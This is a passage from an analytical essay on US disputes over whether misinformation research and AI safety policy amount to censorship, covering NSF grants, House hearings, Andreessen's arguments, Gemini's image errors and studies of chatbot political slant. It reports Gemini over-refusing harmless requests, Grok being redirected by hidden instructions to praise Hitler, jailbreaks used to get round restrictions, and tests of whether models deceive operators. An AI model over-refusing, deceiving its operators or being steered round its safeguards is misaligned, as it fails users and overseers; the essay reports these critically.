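Meedan's project was one of the six that the NSF had given another $5 million, and the material from it deserved more attention than it got. Meedan's slides listed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a type of misinformation and gave the example of criticizing The New York Times for "ignoring Black-on-Asian hate crimes". That criticism is an opinion about a newspaper's priorities, and no fact-checker could show it to be false, though a reader may think it unfair. The slides support the conservative complaint that researchers sometimes classify political opinions as misinformation.

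Staff also quoted a University of Washington researcher, funded by a different NSF programme, who had told an official that countering disinformation was "inherently political" and ultimately a form of censorship. Many people in the field would disagree, but the candid remark came from someone who worked in it and undercut the NSF's public description of the work as non-ideological.

#### How the NSF dealt with reporters

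The emails about the press are probably the most embarrassing for the NSF itself. After Katelynn Richardson of the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, sent the agency basic questions about the grants, officials and grant recipients worked out a media strategy. According to notes from their planning sessions, researchers were advised to call the work "pro-democracy", give examples from both political sides and "use sports metaphors". The group also discussed a blacklist of outlets, but at least one Michigan researcher objected because of how it would look. In February 2023 the programme's director, Michael Pozmantier, told universities that the NSF was not answering people who wanted to attack its programmes, and advised them to ignore such requests too.

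Agencies often prepare their staff for hostile coverage, and the advice about sports metaphors is harmless. Refusing to answer reporters because of what they might write is worse, particularly in a programme meant to increase trust in public information. Accounts differ on whether NSF officials removed videos about the projects. The Washington Times reported that they had, while Richardson testified only that they had privately considered removing some from YouTube.

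### The hearing

At the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024), Darrell Issa, a Republican from California, tried to get the journalist Lee Fang to agree that a federal grant for such tools abridges free speech. Fang, whom the Republicans had invited, had testified at length about firms that monitor social media. He replied, "I believe the potential is there." Issa pressed him twice more. Fang said that it would of course count as abridging free speech if there was evidence of anyone using these government-funded programmes to censor Americans. "Well, clearly, clearly there was," Issa said, but he gave no example.

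Nobody else at the hearing identified a post that a Track F tool had removed. Richardson, whose reporting had started the inquiry, said the tools "open the potential" for broader censorship. She acknowledged that the NSF denied engaging in censorship or working directly with social media platforms.

The potential for censorship matters because software that easily finds every post making a particular claim would help a government that wanted to suppress the claim. It would also help many other people, including a newspaper that wanted to answer it. Its use would raise a constitutional question if officials chose the claims or pressed companies to use the tool. Kelly Armstrong, a Republican from North Dakota, argued that the administration could censor indirectly and avoid a court's scrutiny by paying for such projects. That was a fair concern, since the White House's messages to Facebook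 were already public, but he had no evidence connecting the White House's pressure on Facebook to any of these grants.

Massie offered a simpler answer, introducing into the record a one-page bill that would have ended NSF funding for disinformation research and for Track F. Congress can decide not to fund research that many taxpayers regard as partisan without first proving censorship. But the bill would also have ended Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, the NSF's main programme for computer security research, most of which does not concern people's opinions.

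The hearing also connected the older dispute with AI policy. Massie entered President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI into the record and said that the government was "literally trying to ban math". The order banned no AI models but required companies to report to the government on the most powerful ones. Greg Lukianoff, the head of the free-speech group FIRE, worried about political bias in chatbots and about rules made in the name of safety. These complaints were about what an AI system may say, while the complaint about Track F was that people would use AI to control what humans say. Members did not distinguish between the two, and by December 2024 Jordan's committee had published a report that applied the charge of censorship to AI policy.

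### The replies

Democrats at the hearing spent most of their time on what Donald Trump might do in a second term. Their witness, Norman Eisen of the Brookings Institution, said that the government may support scholarly research on AI. He had only had time for a quick look at the report, but said that much of its evidence seemed to concern legitimate research. When Matt Gaetz, a Republican from Florida, pressed him on MIT's proposal, Eisen asked for the full context but could not supply it himself.

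The next day three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which oversees the NSF, responded in a statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). They called the report a "baseless partisan attack", compared it to earlier Republican attacks on climate scientists, and said that researchers, including students, had received death threats. Death threats are serious whatever the merits of the research. But the three Democrats did not address Michigan's pitch, Meedan's slides or the emails about reporters, so their response was unlikely to persuade anyone who had read those documents.

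The researchers said little in response. Michael Wagner, who led Course Correct, told The College Fix that it was interesting to feature in a report about censorship "when our project censors exactly no one". That fits the tool's design, which was meant to help journalists write corrections. Resnick referred the site to WiseDex's web page. A video there presented the tool as a way for platforms to find posts and then label or remove them, so Wagner's defense would not fully apply to WiseDex.

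There is no public evidence that any platform removed a post because of a Track F tool. Even according to the article on the committee's website, it was unclear whether anyone had finished the tools or whether companies would adopt them.

### The cancelled grants

The dispute over the grants resumed after Trump returned to office and issued his January 2025 order on federal censorship. Later that month the Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, demanded records from Indiana University and announced similar demands to four other universities, including Michigan and Wisconsin. It accused them of creating misinformation centres or tools to identify speech that the Biden administration disliked. Just Security's *Academic Misinformation Researchers are Still Under Attack* interprets the demands as an attempt to enforce Trump's order by threatening universities that depend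 on federal money, and notes that the group cited his orders in its announcement.

Indiana's researchers replied that they did not work with governments or platforms on moderation. Just Security adds that agencies such as the NSF do not direct the research they fund or dictate its findings. The point about findings is right, but in Track F the NSF had chosen both the problem and the goal.

On 18 April 2025 the NSF began to cancel grants that it said did not match its priorities, and it named diversity and misinformation among the subjects affected. It said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation if someone could use that research to infringe Americans' protected speech and so advance a preferred narrative. This was close to the standard that House staff had applied fourteen months earlier, because it judged a tool by how other people might use it. Any reliable method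 of finding posts on a subject could fail such a test.

The rule concerned the purpose of the research and did not single out AI. It covered a project that used machine learning to trace false claims about vaccines, but it was not grounds for cancelling research on whether an AI model follows instructions or can help someone build a weapon.

Within weeks the NSF had cancelled more than a thousand grants. Most concerned diversity or science education, so only a small part funded research on misinformation. Sethuraman Panchanathan, the director whom Jordan had subpoenaed, resigned on 24 April.

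Researchers and states sued, with mixed results. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. That August a judge in New York refused to do the same for sixteen states, partly because he thought claims for lost grant money belonged in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims.

Defenders of the cancellations could say that nobody has a right to a federal grant, and that scientists who lose one can still publish what they like. That is mostly true, although withdrawing money to punish a viewpoint may violate the First Amendment. But anyone who makes this argument accepts that funding and censorship are different, and the case against Track F depended on treating them as nearly the same.

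By August 2026 Democrats on the Science Committee were raising broader concerns about the NSF's independence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, they told Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, that the NSF was 30 to 40 per cent behind the previous year in paying out its money. They also accused his office of influencing the NSF's calls for proposals and possibly some of its decisions on individual grants.

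## Gemini's images and the charge that safety training is censorship

Eight months before the Track F hearing, the investor Marc Andreessen complained in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that governments and activists wanted to control what AI itself could say. As a member of Facebook's board, he had watched the disputes over social media closely. He also had money at stake, since his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

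### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen considered five fears about AI and dismissed four: that it would kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs and cause crippling inequality. He accepted the fifth, that it would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. His charge of censorship concerns only the fear that AI would ruin society through hate speech or misinformation.

Andreessen conceded that any service that carries or produces speech will have some restrictions, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone agrees that child pornography and incitement to violence should be off limits. But he thought that once a company had a system for restricting the worst material, officials, pressure groups and non-profits would inevitably demand that it restrict whatever else they disliked. He said this had been happening in social media for a decade and that the same demands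 were now moving to AI under the name of "alignment". He thought the outcome would matter more this time because AI was likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

Andreessen's links for this passage lead to Wikipedia's article on the Twitter Files, Jim Jordan's subpoena letter to the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and the home page of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Judging by the order of the links, the observatory was his example of a non-governmental body that demands censorship. He published the essay on 6 June 2023, less than three months after Taibbi and Shellenberger testified, and was already using evidence from the campaign against disinformation research to argue against AI alignment.

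The complaint about AI was a little older than the hearing. Elon Musk had objected to "training AI to be woke" in December 2022, but he was giving journalists the Twitter Files that same month, so the complaint hardly had a separate origin.

Facebook's internal messages, which House Republicans published in 2024, later gave the slippery slope some support, since they showed that the company had tightened its Covid rules under official pressure. But "inevitable" is still too strong, because Andreessen himself praised Twitter and Substack as exceptions. *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) reported this in Fortune. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that if we rejected every rule that could be abused, there could be no laws at all. A more basic problem, which Gordon noted, is that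 Andreessen gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

Andreessen's account of the word "alignment" is misleading. He wrote that people who feared extinction had called their subject "AI safety", and that people worried about social harms called theirs "alignment". Researchers generally use "alignment" more broadly, to mean making a system behave as people intend. An AI agent that deletes a company's files after its user told it not to is misaligned, whatever political views it expresses. Andreessen's narrower definition makes a large technical field look like a set of rules about speech.

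But he kept the two groups apart, and he accused the people who feared extinction of other faults. He called them an apocalyptic cult, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI* he said he had found no hypothesis in their books that an experiment could refute. He also divided supporters of AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" who stood to profit, terms he borrowed from the history of Prohibition. His Bootleggers included executives who wanted rules that would shut out start-ups, and researchers whose salaries depended on alarm. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he also has a financial interest in AI regulation.

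### The manifesto and the podcast

Four months later, Andreessen (2023) dropped the distinction in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" together as names for what he called a sixty-year campaign against technology. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) described this as an enemies list, although he had written that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people. The list also includes "sustainability" and "social responsibility", so it is poor evidence that he had worked out a theory connecting AI safety with censorship. But it did group people who study loss of control with people who remove hate speech.

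By December 2024 Andreessen was making a stronger claim in a two-hour interview with Bari Weiss. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* advertised the interview with his view that AI censorship was "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. He said that AI had been a censorship machine from the first day and that this was "100 percent intentional". According to MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative advocacy project, he added that large groups of people inside AI companies write censorship policies and build them into the models, and that many social media censors had moved to these companies to continue their work. David Sacks, whom Trump had just picked as his AI adviser, shared a clip of the interview with the comment "Make Orwell Fiction Again".

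In 2023 Andreessen had mostly blamed outsiders who pressured companies, but now he blamed the companies themselves, which the First Amendment does not bind.

He did describe another kind of government pressure. Hot Air (2024), a conservative commentary site, quotes him as saying that Biden officials told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would allow only a few large companies and would control them. If that is accurate, it should worry anyone who cares about free speech, since officials can pressure a few companies much more easily than hundreds. This is his own account of private meetings, which he said led him to endorse Trump.

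### Did the moderators move to AI?

The claim about staff can be checked, but Andreessen gave no names or numbers in the passages that MRC Free Speech America reported. Some people did move. Dave Willner, who had helped write Facebook's early content rules, ran trust and safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2022 to 2023. There were also research ties. Renée DiResta and others wrote a study with researchers from OpenAI and Georgetown University on how propagandists might misuse language models, and Andreessen's 2023 essay links to the Stanford observatory's page about it.

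Andreessen did not invent the overlap in staff, but its existence doesn't establish its size or meaning. Shulruff and Menking's interviews show that trust-and-safety staff do many jobs with no connection to political speech. A widely used chatbot attracts fraudsters and people who want sexual images of children, and a company would naturally hire people who had dealt with both. Supporting Andreessen's charge would require evidence that former moderators wrote the rules on politics. He also said that AI companies sometimes employ as many censors as engineers, which an insider could document fairly easily.

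The claim is weakest for researchers who study loss of control. Jacobs wrote in his notes that most people worried about AI are not the ones who wanted speech codes on social media. His example was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI would probably kill everyone and whom nobody would call woke. He was writing about the danger years before the large platforms had misinformation policies.

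### What Gemini drew

In his 2024 interview Andreessen did have an example, Google's Gemini chatbot. At the start of February 2024, Google had added a feature that let Gemini draw people, and within three weeks users were posting the results. Gizmodo (2024) described images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Other users shared images of female popes and a Black George Washington. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

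The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), the executive responsible, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users are all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as soldiers of a particular army. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Raghavan said that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should certainly have got that picture.

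Google had an obvious interest in calling this an accident, but the pictures are fairly good evidence that it was one, because nobody trying to promote diversity would choose to draw Black Nazis. Raghavan also conceded much of the critics' argument by acknowledging that Google's staff had deliberately changed who appeared in the pictures. Andreessen's word "intentional" accurately describes that decision, but probably not the results.

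Raghavan did not explain how the feature got through testing. Most of the errors that made the news were failures to show white people where they should have appeared, and anyone who tested the feature by asking for a medieval pope would have noticed the problem. One plausible explanation is that the testers were looking for pictures with too few minorities and hardly thought about the opposite mistake. That would fit the conservative complaint that people in these companies share the same assumptions, even if nobody intended the result.

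Because people could check it themselves, the episode probably persuaded many who had doubted the earlier accusations. To judge the claim about 22 million tweets, a reader had to work through a long report and understand its counting method. With Gemini, anyone could type a request and look at the result, and Google admitted the fault within days. Platforms could blame users' reports or official advice for removing a post, but there was no dispute that Google had made the decision here, since it had built, tuned and released the feature.

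The pictures were still a different kind of wrong from those alleged in *Murthy*, because nobody lost an account or had a post taken down. The word "censorship" fits Gemini's refusals better than it fits the pictures. A false picture of the Continental Army resembles a bad illustration in a history book, and people have good reason to object to one, especially from a company so many of them rely on for information. House Republicans later argued that federal AI policy had caused the errors, but Raghavan mentioned no such influence.

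It is also unclear how much the episode reveals about safety training. Raghavan wrote that the feature ran on a separate image model, Imagen 2, and that Google had "tuned" it. He did not say whether that meant further training or instructions that the software added to users' requests.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers can shape a chatbot's answers at three points. The researchers Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, describe each of them.

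The developer first chooses the text the model learns from. Filters remove duplicates, personal information and unwanted websites, sometimes by crude methods such as counting dirty words. This is the most fundamental form of control, because a model cannot easily repeat a fact that was not in its training text. It is also the most expensive, because changing the text means training the model again.

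Safety training is part of the next stage. In the most common method, people compare answers and mark the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score well. Some developers replace part of this human judgement with written principles, which are easier to change than thousands of human ratings. The chatbot uses these principles to criticise and revise its own drafts.

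Finally, the developer can add controls that operate while the chatbot is running. Most chatbots receive hidden instructions before the user's first message, and separate programs may check the request or the answer and block it. The developer can update these controls in minutes without changing the model itself.

At the second stage, a chatbot learns to refuse from examples. If developers use raters or principles to reward it for declining to explain how to build a bomb, it also learns to decline similar requests, some of them innocent. A chemistry student and a poisoner may use many of the same words. Developers can reduce this problem by also rewarding helpful answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, but with any setting, the chatbot will still refuse some harmless requests and answer some dangerous ones.

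A political slant can arise in the same way without anyone writing a political rule. Raters who mostly share an outlook will tend to prefer answers that seem fair to them, and the reward model will learn that preference. Ball and Hackemann point out that a company could also create a slant on purpose, by selecting and briefing its raters to favour its own ideology.

A chatbot's slant may already be in the text it was trained on. Researchers have found that Western chatbots hold back on some subjects when users write in simplified Chinese. Ball and Hackemann attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over what people publish in that language. The developers presumably did not intend it. An English-language model could absorb the leanings of newspapers, universities and internet forums in much the same way, so a slant in its answers does not show who put it there.

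### Measuring the slant

Shortly before the Gemini episode, Greg Lukianoff of FIRE asked a chatbot for poems about members of Congress. At the Track F hearing, he presented the results as a sign of political bias. Comparing a chatbot's answers to the same request about different politicians is a sound method in principle. But a chatbot may answer the same question differently on another day, so a few poems cannot distinguish a consistent bias from chance. He also objected that safety rules would let a small number of people decide what everyone else could ask.

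Larger studies have since found a slant. In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and collected about 180,000 judgements. People, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left, so the finding cannot simply reflect Republicans' distrust of technology companies. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as more neutral.

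This design measures whether answers seem slanted to readers. An accurate answer can seem slanted if one party disputes the facts, and the study was not meant to distinguish such answers from biased ones. It also tested finished products, so it could not show whether the slant came from the training text, the raters or a hidden instruction.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published what amounts to a much larger version of Lukianoff's test. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and each pair had one request from the left and one from the right. A model scored well if it gave both the same quality of help. Two Claude models scored 94 and 95 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97, Musk's Grok 4 96, OpenAI's GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66.

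Anthropic was evaluating its own product and used a Claude model as the main grader, so the small differences among the top-scoring models mean little. The gap between those models and Llama 4 is harder to dismiss. The two studies are compatible, because a model can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still lean left when answering open questions.

Neither study traces a slant to safety training, which would require comparing models before and after the later stages of training. In 2024, David Rozado tried this by giving eleven political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and to several base models, which had not yet had that later training. Most of the chatbots came out left of centre, while the base models came out near the centre on average. This suggests that the slant comes from the later training. But the base models often gave incoherent answers, which tend to average out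 near the middle whatever the model has learned, so Rozado did not treat the comparison as conclusive.

Even a clean finding that models shift to the left during later training would not show that safety training caused the shift. The later training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and raters' preferences affect all of that. The shift could come from training in politeness as easily as from training in what to refuse.

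Critics can fairly reply that users need not care which stage caused the slant, because the developer controls every stage and sells the result. If people across the political spectrum see a slant, the developer could do more to correct it. This is a good argument for asking companies to test for slant and publish the results, but it does not show that they meant to suppress anything. Anthropic says it uses training to make Claude more even-handed, so the method critics blame for the slant may also help reduce it.

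The tests need improvement. Ball and Hackemann complain that existing measures of political bias usually cover one country, a few topics and a single left-right scale. Such a measure could miss a model whose answers flatter whichever government is in power.

### A censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann make the most careful version of the charge against alignment. They argue that their own colleagues are unintentionally building tools for censors, because a method that makes a chatbot withhold bomb-making instructions can also make it withhold a historical fact. House staff had reasoned similarly about Track F, judging the tools by how others might use them, but Ball and Hackemann can point to cases where such use has happened.

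Most of their examples come from China. The country's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to test a model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that it must refuse to answer. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists from the Financial Times watched one Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

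Ball and Hackemann's main American example is Musk, who publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disliked. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions, and it began to promote claims of a white genocide in South Africa. After an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", it praised Hitler. Ball and Hackemann also cite the Trump administration, which pressured companies to change their models and made that pressure official policy in a 2025 order on "woke AI".

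These cases support Andreessen's fear that whoever controls AI will use it to control opinion. They give much less support to his view of who is to blame, because those using the tools are a one-party state, a billionaire who shares his complaint about woke AI, and officials of an administration he endorsed.

It is less clear how much blame alignment research deserves. A government that wants to control chatbots can ban foreign ones, as China has done, and blocking a list of words requires no alignment research. Ball and Hackemann acknowledge the point about bans, and their argument is stronger for newer methods. A classifier that detects an idea however someone phrases it works considerably better than a list of words, including for censorship.

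They want the research to continue, because badly aligned systems can also hurt people. They want developers to disclose how they align their models and independent testers to check the results. They also want enough competing models that users can leave one they distrust. Competition matters most in the United States, where the First Amendment may well protect an owner who deliberately slants a chatbot.

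Ball and Hackemann also describe a libertarian position that goes further than their own. Microsoft does not inspect what people type in Word, and on this view a chatbot's maker should not decide what an adult may ask. Jailbreaks, the tricks users find to get round a model's restrictions, would then be a kind of insurance, like virtual private networks for people whose government blocks websites. The comparison with Word is weak in one respect, because Word contains no information about making a nerve agent and so offers little help to a would-be poisoner.

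### Which work the charge fits

In a 2023 reply to Andreessen, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said Andreessen had conflated worries about misalignment with "trust and safety". Patel was right about most of the research, but the charge of censorship comes closer to fitting some of the three kinds of AI work than others.

The censorship charge fits content rules best. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid a lawful political question is limiting what its users can learn, and its reasons may be political. Ball and Hackemann use a dictionary definition under which any authority that keeps ideas from the public is a censor, and a company with few competitors could meet it. Some people would reserve the word for governments. A user who gets a refusal can usually try another chatbot, so the complaint becomes more serious as the number of good alternatives falls.

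Google tried to keep Gemini from producing pictures that left people out, and the correction led it to produce historically false pictures and refuse reasonable requests. Conservatives were right to object to that correction, but their objection does not apply to studies that only measure bias, such as *Gender Shades*.

The charge hardly applies to research on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Tests of whether a model can help build a weapon, or will deceive its operators, are measurements. The exception is research on making refusals hard to get around. A method that stops a model from explaining nerve agents, however cleverly the user asks, would work just as well on questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and its inventors cannot choose who will use it. Andreessen's essay does not easily resolve this problem, because he accepted the danger that such refusals are meant to reduce,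 which is that AI will help criminals and terrorists.

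## The House report that called AI safety policy censorship

On 18 December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to office, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee and its Weaponization Subcommittee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. Marc Andreessen, an investor and blogger, had been making a similar charge for eighteen months, but the staff worked for a committee that could issue subpoenas and write laws. They also made the charge against specific federal measures, including the AI Safety Institute's tests of new models, so readers could compare it with the documents.

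### From social media to AI

The staff began by arguing that officials had abused their influence over social media companies. The staff expected them to do the same with AI, which could shape even more of what people read and write.

The staff warned of two threats. The first was "AI-powered censorship," their term for the use of AI to find and suppress what people post. This was the complaint about the National Science Foundation's Track F grants. The second was "censored AI," their term for pressure on developers to restrict what their models will say. Because companies could legally have ignored most of the federal measures on AI, the staff also had to argue that the companies' voluntary commitments were coercive in practice.

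The prediction was reasonable. Facebook's internal messages show officials pressuring the company over lawful posts, and an official who wanted to do that in 2021 would have similar reasons to pressure the maker of a popular chatbot. But the committee had emails showing the pressure in 2021, while for AI it had to infer pressure mostly from public policy documents.

### What the earlier campaign supplied

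The report opens with a section on past censorship, whose footnotes cite the committee's own reports on the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP) and the National Science Foundation. The staff cited a third committee report, announced in *Weaponization Committee Exposes the Biden White House Censorship Regime in New Report* (2024), to show that companies had to comply with the government's wishes. It describes how Facebook, YouTube and Amazon changed their content rules in response to White House criticism in 2021. This is the best evidence the staff borrowed, because Facebook's parent company Meta, YouTube's owner Google and Amazon all develop AI too, and their executives would have remembered what happened when they resisted.

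The staff also imagined a successor to the EIP equipped with AI. A group with good software could search hundreds of millions of posts and report every one that repeated a rumour, which the EIP's analysts could never have done by hand. The worry is sensible, and the WiseDex team in Michigan had proposed something similar. But platforms had often taken no visible action on the EIP's reports, and they would still make the decisions if reports came faster, although a platform that received millions of them might be tempted to let software handle them.

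Other Republicans made the same connection. In an undated document, the Senate Commerce Committee wrote that CISA had focused on social media and that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were now turning to AI. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the Weaponization Subcommittee, wrote an opinion article, *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, that presented the Track F report and *Censorship's Next Frontier* as successive stages of one investigation.

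These links are much stronger evidence of continuity than the hyperlinks in Andreessen's essay. The same subcommittee, under the same chairman, developed a theory about social media and then openly applied it to AI, citing its own work. Its members may simply have believed that the theory was true of both. The AI report also repeated the weak half of the theory, its claims about researchers.

### Were the commitments voluntary?

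In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Most of the commitments concerned security. The companies agreed to have testers search their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also agreed to share information about risks and to guard the files that contain an unreleased model. Two commitments were more closely related to speech. The companies agreed to develop ways of marking AI-made sound and pictures, and to prioritize research on social harms, including bias.

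The staff had reason to question the word "voluntary". The government can regulate these companies, sue them and buy their products, so an invitation from the White House is harder to refuse than one from a trade association. President Biden was also preparing an executive order on AI, and a company that refused to sign could expect less say in its contents.

But companies had other reasons to sign. The promises brought good publicity, and several companies were already doing much of what they promised. Andreessen himself thought large developers wanted regulation because it would burden their smaller rivals. If he was right, some signatories were not pressured into signing. A court would look for a threat or for government control over a company's decisions, and a White House ceremony is weak evidence of either.

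To show censorship, the staff needed evidence that officials had pressed a company to change its model's answers on lawful subjects. Proof of other coercion would not have been enough. If officials had forced OpenAI to test whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus, critics might reasonably have called that regulation without a law, but the test would not have stopped anyone from saying anything.

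### Sorting the timeline

The staff presented federal AI policy as a timeline, which makes it look like a single effort, but the main measures of the period dealt with at least three different subjects.

| Measure | Bias | Misinformation | Security testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022 | Protection from "algorithmic discrimination" | Not a main subject | General advice to test systems before use |
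| White House commitments, 2023 to 2024 | Research on avoiding harmful bias | Marking AI-made sound and pictures | Tests for weapons and hacking risks; protection of unreleased models |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Guidance on housing, public benefits and criminal justice | Guidance on labelling AI-made content | Compulsory reports on the most powerful models |
| Generative AI profile, July 2024 | Suggested tests and measurements | Suggested checks on a model's output | Suggested checks for weapons information and security flaws |
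| AI Safety Institute agreements, August 2024 | Not a subject of the tests published that year | Not a subject of the tests published that year | Access to models before and after release |

The entries on bias mix two problems. "Algorithmic discrimination" often refers to problems such as software unfairly rejecting job applicants or tenants, and correcting that restricts nobody's speech. But officials who ask a developer to correct bias in a chatbot are asking for the chatbot to give different answers. Conservatives who disliked the administration's idea of fairness had good reason to be uneasy about that, even if officials made no threat.

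The misinformation entries are the closest to the old dispute. They dealt largely with provenance, the record of where a picture or recording came from and how it has been altered. Labeling a picture as AI-made is milder than removing it, though labels can still be contentious, as the arguments over Twitter's labels showed.

The security entries have the least to do with opinion, because a model's ability to find flaws in software does not depend on the political slant of its answers. The only important legal duty in the timeline, to report on the most powerful models, is among these entries, so the government used compulsion mainly where the charge of censorship was weakest. Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office.

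### Two sentences from NIST

The generative AI profile came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and housed the AI Safety Institute. The profile is a long list of suggestions for organisations that build or use AI systems, grouped by twelve risks. The staff quoted two of the suggestions as evidence that NIST wanted companies to police misinformation.

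In one, NIST recommended tools that "identify patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation". The sentence begins with analysing provenance, spotting anomalies in data and checking digital signatures, so NIST seems to have been thinking mainly of forged or altered material. But it did not define misinformation, and a company could read the phrase more broadly.

The other suggestion is to check a model's output for "harmful content, potential misinformation, and CBRN-related or NCII content". The staff stopped quoting after "misinformation", which left out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) and intimate images shared without consent (NCII). The cut was misleading because it made a general safety check look like a check on opinions. The full sentence still supports the staff's case a little, because NIST did list potential misinformation as something for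 companies to look for.

The House report would have made a stronger case with a different passage, in which NIST suggested content filters to prevent a model from generating "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content", citing child sexual abuse material and intimate images as examples. Few people would object to filtering those, but "inappropriate" could cover almost anything, and a filter for "false" statements requires somebody to decide what is true. A federal agency should have been more careful with those words after the disputes over Covid.

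Other suggestions point the other way. NIST advised companies to examine whether filtering hate speech from training data introduces bias, which a critic of safety training might have asked for. It also wanted new ways of measuring risk to preserve a model's ability to give factually accurate answers.

None of this was compulsory. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues describe the risk framework that the profile accompanies as "intended for voluntary use", and NIST had no power to punish a company for ignoring it. The staff's suspicion was not absurd, because voluntary standards can become hard to avoid if courts or government buyers start to rely on them. But to support it, the staff would have needed an example of that happening, or of a developer that changed its model's political answers because of the profile.

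### How a testing agreement became a gatekeeper

On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release, and the institute would study the risks and suggest improvements. The House staff described the institute as a gatekeeper for censorship.

The description relies on reading several documents together. The institute was part of NIST, which had published advice that mentioned bias and misinformation. The agreements gave the institute early access to models. The staff inferred that the institute could therefore require a model to follow the advice before its public release.

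The agreements did not make the institute a gatekeeper, because OpenAI and Anthropic could release a model whatever the testers found. The institute's published work in 2024 also concerned models' abilities and safeguards, not their politics. In November it reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had tested with its British counterpart. They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards stood up to users who tried to get round them. The institute published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December, the same day as the House report.

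The work on safeguards comes closest to what the staff feared, because a company could also use stronger refusals to block political questions. The institute also ran a consortium with outside organisations, and one of the consortium's working groups dealt with AI-generated content. The institute's remit was wider than weapons and hacking, and a future administration could have widened it further.

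A permanent channel between a federal agency and the leading developers also deserves some scrutiny, for the reason Eugene Volokh gave about requests to social media platforms. Officials who see every important model before release have many chances to make informal requests, and outsiders may never hear of them. Congress could have required the institute to publish its recommendations to companies, which would have been a better response to this risk than calling the institute a censor on the evidence available in 2024. In 2025, the word "safety" was removed from the institute's name.

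### Federal policy and Gemini

The staff cited the pictures that Google's Gemini generated in February 2024 as an example of censored AI, and blamed them on federal policy. The dates rule out part of this explanation, because NIST published its profile five months after Google switched the feature off. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic came later still and did not involve Google.

Some measures did come early enough to have influenced Google. The company had signed the White House commitments in July 2023, including the promise about research on bias, and Biden issued his executive order that October. Google could have wanted to please an administration that often talked about equity. Hageman's office later pointed out that Adobe's Firefly image generator had made similar mistakes, and Adobe had also signed the commitments.

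But companies were adjusting their image generators for diversity before any of this. In July 2022, three months before the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, OpenAI announced that DALL-E 2 would show a wider range of people when users did not specify race or sex. Google's AI principles, which include avoiding unfair bias, date from 2018. Developers shared a technical problem, because models trained on pictures from the internet tend to reproduce their stereotypes, and they employed many people who cared about it. This is enough to explain why two companies made the same mistake, though Washington may also have encouraged them.

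In a press release about another bill, Rep. Harriet Hageman's office quoted a Gemini response that justified its pictures as a "more accurate and inclusive representation" of history. The response is poor evidence of why Gemini produced them, because a chatbot asked to explain its behaviour generates a plausible answer and usually has no record of why its developer made a particular decision. A message from an official to Google would be much better evidence, but the committee was still asking for one three months after publishing the report.

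### Sixteen letters

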